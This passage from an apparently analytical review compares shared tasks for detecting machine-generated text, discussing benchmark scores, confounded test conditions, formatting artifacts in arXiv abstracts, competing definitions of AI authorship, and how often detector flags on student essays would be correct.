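| SemEval, 2024 | Student essays | English | Text type, GPT-4 | Accuracy | 0.885 | 0.969 |
| SemEval, 2024 | Essays, news and others | Four | Languages, text types, generators | Accuracy | 0.809 | 0.960 |
| IberAuTexTification, 2024 | How-to articles, chat | Six | Text types | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.805 |
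| PAN, 2024 | Mostly news, in pairs | Mostly English | Alterations, ELOQUENT's texts | Mean of five measures | – | 0.924 |
| ALTA, 2024 | Sentences in news articles | English | Nothing | Kappa | 0.846 | 0.942 |
| COLING Task 1, 2025 | Reviews, essays, news and others | English | Source collections | Macro-F1 | 0.734 | 0.831 |
| COLING Task 1, 2025 | News, answers, reports and others | Fifteen | Source collections, some languages | Macro-F1 | 0.742 | 0.792 |
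| Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge, 2025 | Essays | English | Writers, questions | Macro-F1 | 0.478 | 0.999 |
| Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge, 2025 | Essays | Arabic | Writers, questions | Macro-F1 | 0.461 | 0.984 |
| RAID task, 2025 | Eight text types | English | Nothing | Detection rate at 5% false positives | 0.790 | 0.994 |
| AINL-Eval, 2025 | Abstracts | Russian | DeepSeek-V3, two fields | Accuracy | 0.811 | 0.864 |
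| M-DAIGT, 2025 | News | English | Nothing | F1 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| AraGenEval, 2025 | News | Arabic | Machine articles that fooled a detector | F1 | – | 0.864 |
| PAN, 2025 | Fiction, news, essays | English | o1, alterations | Mean of five measures | 0.922 | 0.989 |
| AbjadGenEval, 2026 | News | Arabic | Unexplained differences | F1 | – | 0.927 |
| AbjadGenEval, 2026 | News | Urdu | Apparently nothing | F1 | – | 0.888 |
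| PAN, 2026 | As in 2025 | English | New models, alterations | Mean of five measures | 0.968 | 0.975 |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because the measures and the share of machine-generated texts differ. A program that labeled every text machine-generated would score 0.525 on SemEval's English essays and 0.728 at PAN 2026. The winner's lead over the baseline is a better basis for comparison, but only if the baseline performs reasonably well. In the essay challenge, the baseline did worse than guessing, which makes the winner's lead look very large.

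### Where the results agree and disagree

Detectors scored at least 0.99 in four of the seven tests that apparently contained nothing new. RuATD's low score is consistent with its very short texts, and the Urdu task's organisers had filtered out the most obvious machine-generated articles. A near-perfect score on a random split is therefore normal and is weak evidence of a particular method's quality.

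Testing detectors on types of text missing from their training data had no consistent effect on scores. The best scores were between 0.71 and 0.81 when the new types were reviews, news, how-to articles and chat messages, but SemEval's winner scored 0.969 on essays, which were also new. Essays may be easy to classify even without training on them, as they were in the *M4GT-Bench* experiments.

Generators that were new to a detector also varied in how hard they were to detect. PAN's detectors had little trouble with o1, while Rosati's detector missed most of BLOOM's text when its training data excluded BLOOM. In *MULTITuDE*'s news experiments, detectors that did well on GPT-4's articles also tended to do well on Vicuna's (a correlation of 0.88) and badly on LLaMA's (−0.49). Vicuna is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, so the resemblance between generators seems to depend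 more on the text they learned to imitate than on their architecture, although *MULTITuDE* suggests architecture as the reason.

A genre can also be hard to classify even when it is in the training data. The training data for COLING's multilingual task included news, but no team labelled more than 65.1% of the news articles correctly. Grape, the winning team, did far better on government reports, which were not in the training data, though all of those reports were in Chinese.

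### Why a fall in score is hard to explain

A test from new sources can change the generator, the domain, the language and the human writers at once. If accuracy falls from 96% to 66%, any of these changes could have contributed. Tests that change only one of them at a time are needed to separate their effects.

The following numbers are invented. Each of the four tests has equal numbers of human and machine texts, and all four use the same detector and threshold.

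| Invented results | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar generator | **96% accuracy**: flags 4% of human texts, misses 4% of machine texts | **84% accuracy**: flags 20%, misses 12% |
| New generator | **90% accuracy**: flags 4%, misses 16% | **66% accuracy**: flags 20%, misses 48% |

The new generator alone costs six points and the new domain alone costs 12. Together they cost 30, which is 12 more than the sum. Statisticians call this extra loss an interaction:

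$$66-84-90+96=-12$$

The false positive rate depends only on the domain here, because both rows use the same human texts. Adding text from the new generator to the training data might lower the 48% miss rate on machine texts, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce false positives. Reducing those requires adding human texts from the new domain.

Suppose a second detector also scores 96% on familiar material and 66% when the generator and domain are both new, but 92% when only the generator is new and 70% when only the domain is new. The new domain then accounts for 26 of the 30 points lost, the new generator accounts for the other 4, and there is no interaction. The two detectors would look identical in a competition that reported only the 96% and 66% scores.

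With four such factors, a full comparison needs 16 tests. Organisers could often run some of these with data they already have. SemEval's English essays came from both familiar generators and GPT-4, so separate scores for each generator would have shown the effect of GPT-4 with the domain held constant. Organisers also need to account for the source of the human text. In AbjadGenEval, an Arabic detector flagged at most about 1% of human articles as machine-generated in the validation set but 17% in the test set, although both sets contained only news.

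### CEAID: languages under matched conditions

Language comparisons in SemEval and COLING have the same problem, because each language had its own mix of genres and generators. Macko and Kopal avoided this in *CEAID* by using news and social media posts, and machine texts from the same eight generators, for all seven Central European languages. They fine-tuned four models on each of the 31 possible combinations of Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian and Polish. Every combination had 3,944 training texts in total, so adding languages did not increase the amount of training data. Slovak and Slovenian were used only for testing.

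| Training languages (mean ROC-AUC) | All seven | German | Slovak, not in training | Slovenian, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| German, Hungarian, Polish | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.969 | 0.953 |
| German, Polish | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.967 | 0.951 |
| Polish | 0.954 | 0.925 | 0.958 | 0.945 |
| German | 0.946 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| Croatian | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.859 |

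A second language helped, but a third, fourth or fifth added almost nothing if the first two were German and Polish. All five single-language versions ranked in the bottom ten. But the differences were small, and only about a third of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant.

Detectors performed almost as well on Slovak, which they had not been trained on, as on their training languages. Slovenian was harder, and a training language's closeness to Slovenian did not predict how much it would help. Croatian, a close relative, was the worst language to train on, while German and Polish worked much better. These results suggest that mismatched data caused much of the apparent difficulty of particular languages in the competitions.

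All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, so the losses may not be as small in more distant languages. In *MULTITuDE*, detectors trained on English averaged a macro-F1 of 0.93 in English but 0.54 in Arabic. Tripling the English training data raised the Arabic score only to 0.56, whereas a similar amount of data split among English, Spanish and Russian raised it to 0.85.

ROC-AUC also doesn't show whether a detector needs a different threshold for each language. A school using one of the CEAID detectors on Slovenian essays could therefore get many wrong verdicts despite the detector's high score, as some teams did at SemEval.

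The best fine-tuned detector scored 0.976 over all seven languages, compared with 0.790 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.768 for Binoculars. But the fine-tuned detectors were trained on the same generators and text types as the test, so the experiment isolates the effect of language and does not measure how well they would detect text from a new model.

Machine-generated text was easier to detect in news than in social media, with best scores of 0.995 and 0.951. Macko and Kopal suggest this is because news articles are longer and more formal. But the generators wrote news articles from headlines and produced social media posts by paraphrasing human ones, so even this carefully matched study can't separate the effect of genre from the effect of how the text was generated.

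### Accidents of the data

High scores may also come from quirks in the data that have nothing to do with authorship. Gritsai and colleagues looked for signs of this in data from seven competitions and eight research collections. They ran the three detectors whose results appear in earlier sections, and also took three measurements on samples of 1,000 texts.

For the first, they treated the words of a text as points in a mathematical space and estimated how many dimensions the points occupied. They did this for successive stretches of each text and compared the human distribution of results, $h$, with the machine distribution, $m$:

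$$\left|D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,m)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\,\|\,h)\right|$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Gritsai and colleagues take a low result to mean that human and machine texts are similar, but this does not follow. The formula measures the difference between the divergences in the two directions, which is zero for two bell curves of equal width however far apart they are.

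For the other two measurements, the researchers replaced words with synonyms at a probability of 70%, or reordered 70% of the sentences, and measured how far a language model's representation of each text moved. They argue that in good data, the representations of human and machine texts should move by similar amounts.

RuATD had the worst result on both of these measurements, yet the fine-tuned detector had its lowest F1 (0.765) on that dataset. If the measurements identified data with easy clues, the detector should have done well. Many RuATD texts are too short for reordering their sentences to be meaningful, which may explain the extreme result. Gritsai and colleagues conclude that every dataset failed at least one check, but they don't define a passing score. Their survey gives good reason to inspect competition data, but these measurements are weak evidence about which datasets are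 flawed.

#### Line breaks in arXiv abstracts

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) identified a much more specific flaw. It studied ten sets of English scientific texts, including the arXiv abstracts and peer reviews in the SemEval and COLING data. A simple classifier achieved macro-F1 scores from 0.833 to 0.997 using 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the frequency of digits and line breaks, without any information about which words occurred. Voznyuk works at Advacheck, whose detector won COLING's English track.

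The classifier scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the three arXiv sets because the human and machine abstracts were formatted differently. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the generators returned text without line breaks. In SemEval's arXiv data, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine ones. After the researchers removed such formatting differences, the classifier's score on the three sets fell to about 0.74.

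They then tested whether existing detectors used this clue. They gave machine abstracts the line lengths and punctuation style of human ones without changing a word. As a control, they applied the formatting typical of machine abstracts. After subtracting the reversals in the control, a RoBERTa detector trained on HC3 reversed 42% to 58% of its correct decisions on arXiv abstracts. These percentages apply to a minority of the texts, because in the SemEval set the detector caught only 159 of 500 machine abstracts and lost about 72 of those. The study's abstract gives 20–27% as the share of reversed decisions, but that range is the average fall in the detector's score.

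The effect was the opposite in a set where the machine texts had line breaks and the human texts did not, which supports the researchers' explanation. RADAR's scores hardly changed on the arXiv sets. Giving human texts machine formatting reversed at most 2% of correct decisions for any of the three detectors tested, so the formatting clue mainly led detectors to miss machine text.

Whether a detector can use the formatting clue also depends on its design. RoBERTa receives line breaks as part of its input, while DeBERTa v3 discards them. RoBERTa scored above 0.99 on the arXiv sets, but when trained on them it scored 0.333 on four other benchmarks, which means it gave every text the same label. Its average on those benchmarks rose to 0.652 when the formatting was removed before training.

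RoBERTa scored about 0.77 on cleaned arXiv texts and DeBERTa between 0.69 and 0.77, but word counts alone reached at least 0.88. The fine-tuned models had evidently not learned to use all the information in the wording, so these experiments do not show that abstracts are hard to classify without line breaks.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy compare their simple classifier with the winners of SemEval and COLING, which is unfair to the winners. Their classifier was tested on the same kinds of text it was trained on, while SemEval's English winner was tested on essays, which were missing from its training data, and COLING's was tested on texts from new collections. Line breaks in training abstracts could have helped with SemEval's essays only if the essays had the same flaw. They could have hurt results by teaching detectors a rule that failed in the test, which would help explain why RoBERTa flagged so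 many cleaned human texts in *M4GT-Bench*. But RoBERTa systems still came second at SemEval and third in COLING's English track, so the flaw did not prevent good results.

The study covers only scientific English, and its classifier did not predict how badly detectors trained on one dataset would perform on others. With only ten datasets, it could have missed a moderate relationship. But the check takes few resources, and organisers could run it before releasing their data. In RAID, where Dugan and colleagues removed the most obvious clues by hand, the score fell by only three points.

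### What should count as AI text

Even if the data were clean, organisers would still have to decide how to label it. COLING's organisers counted human writing polished by a model as machine-generated, while PAN gave such writing its own category in 2025, so a detector's answer for the same text could be marked correct in one competition and wrong in the other.

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much such choices matter. They asked 99 people to write with and without a language model, in an editor that recorded every change and prompt. After they removed texts with long passages pasted from elsewhere, 362 remained. Human and machine wording alternated about 23 times per text on average, while SemEval's boundary subtask allowed one switch and ALTA's 2024 articles had at most two.

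The researchers then labelled the same texts under different definitions. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, gave these results:

| What counts as AI text | GPTZero: F1 | GPTZero: other text flagged | Pangram: F1 | Pangram: other text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text with at least half its words from a model | 0.908 | 11.5% | 0.932 | 15.5% |
| A sentence with at least half its words from a model | 0.869 | 18.1% | 0.850 | 33.5% |
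| Such a sentence, if it answers the task or adds a key idea | 0.448 | 50.0% | 0.436 | 56.1% |
| Such a sentence, unless the writer asked only for polishing | 0.255 | 54.3% | 0.250 | 60.1% |

The last two definitions resemble the rules that universities set. Under them, both products flagged at least half of the permitted sentences. The products were still as good at recognising machine wording, but they analyse only the wording of a text and have no access to the writer's request, so they can't tell a sentence that a model polished from one it invented.

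Some of the error rates depend on Dycke and colleagues' decisions to count "mixed" answers as AI and GPTZero's refusals to judge a sentence as errors. A language model applied the last two rules, though it agreed well with two human annotators. Under the first definition, seven of the eight other detectors flagged at least 95% of the texts that did not count as AI. Several ranked the texts reasonably well, so these false positives probably came from their thresholds.

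COLING's English test used texts from MixSet. Dycke and colleagues estimate that in about a third of MixSet's AI-labelled texts, less than half the wording came from a model. Under a majority rule, these would count as human. Some of Advacheck's "errors" on MixSet may therefore reflect a different definition of authorship.

Even a perfect record of who wrote each word would not always show a journal whether someone had broken its rules. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) gives the example of two peer reviewers. One writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences permit. The other breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but writes every word of the review alone. A detector would be more likely to flag the first review. Rules also differ between conferences. In 2026, ICLR required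 authors to declare language editing by a model, but NeurIPS did not.

### From error rates to 1,000 essays

Where a school does want to know whether a model wrote a whole essay, it needs to know how often a flag is correct. That depends on the detector's error rates and on the share of generated essays, $\pi$:

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{\pi(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

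*StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) reports a false positive rate of 0.006 and a false negative rate of 0.018 for PAN's 2025 winner, compared with 0.106 and 0.093 for PAN's word-count baseline.

| | PAN 2025 winner | Word-count baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Generated essays flagged, out of 100 | 98.2 | 90.7 |
| Human essays flagged, out of 900 | 5.4 | 95.4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 49% |
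| The same share if only 10 of the 1,000 essays are generated | 62% | 8% |

In the school, the baseline would wrongly accuse about 95 students and the winner about five, although their scores in PAN's ranking, 0.922 and 0.989, look fairly close. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia make a similar calculation for a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations at a false positive rate of 1%. If 5% of authors broke the rules, the detector would flag 800 of them and 190 innocent authors. If only 1% did, it would flag 160 violators and 198 innocent authors.

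PAN's rates may not hold for a particular school. They are averages over parts of a test that included news and nineteenth-century fiction as well as essays, and the essay parts had only 340 human texts. A detector that flagged none of 340 human essays could still have an underlying false positive rate of nearly 1%. The volunteers who wrote those essays also don't represent language learners, whose essays COLING's English baseline flagged especially often. If PAN's winner flagged 10% of a school's human essays, it would wrongly flag 90 students, and only about half of its flags would be correct.

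New generators and human editing can also change the false negative rate. On PAN's 2026 test, the 2025 winner still flagged under 1% of human texts but missed 7% of machine texts. At those rates, at least 91% of its flags on the 1,000 essays would be correct. This is encouraging evidence that error rates can stay stable for a year, though PAN had added no new domains. Macko (2025), who built the detector, described robustness to unfamiliar data as a challenge.

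### Outside data, sealed software and tuning data

The competitions' rules also affected what their scores measured.

| | Outside training data | What teams submitted | Material for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval, 2024 | Forbidden, according to Spiegel and Macko | Answers, after about three weeks with the test texts | Development set with unlimited attempts |
| COLING Task 1, 2025 | Forbidden | Answers, after six days with the test texts | A random split, plus texts from other collections |
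| Kaggle, 2023–24 | Allowed, and in practice necessary | Code that could train on the test essays | Scores on part of the final test |
| PAN, 2025 | Allowed | Sealed software | Labelled validation texts and a second, hidden set |

Gritsai and colleagues connect near-perfect scores with permission to use outside data, but the competitions' rules do not fit that explanation well. SemEval banned outside data, and its winner still reached 96.9%. COLING also banned it, although Gritsai and colleagues count COLING among the competitions that did not.

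How a team used outside data probably mattered more than whether it could use any. After an earlier system scored only 0.54 on AuTexTification's data, Ochab and colleagues collected 563,571 texts from eight datasets and trained a classifier on word and grammar patterns for PAN 2025. It scored 0.897, below the word-count baseline. Macko used 2,000 outside texts to choose between versions of the winning detector. The two systems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but outside texts can be used to test a detector on unfamiliar material as well as to train it.

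Results on PAN's hidden validation set poorly predicted results on the final test. The version of Ochab and colleagues' system that did best on the validation set, with 0.951, scored 0.915 on the unaltered part of the final test, below another version that went from 0.933 to 0.921. COLING's organisers provided texts from other collections and released the labels for those texts when the test phase began, so teams could adjust their thresholds one last time. The English texts were poorly suited to this because the human and machine ones came from different collections.

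According to *A Multi-Strategy Approach for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), teams at M-DAIGT received the test texts in an unlabelled file. They could therefore inspect the texts before answering, as teams at SemEval could. PAN prevents this by using sealed software.

The competitions differed just as much in how they set thresholds. PAN fixed the threshold at 0.5, while the RAID organisers fitted one to each detector and domain. Thorat's DeBERTa detector, which did badly at PAN 2026 mainly because of its threshold, would probably have scored very well under RAID's rules. A school could get some of the same benefit by setting its threshold using essays it knows its own students wrote, if it has enough of them.
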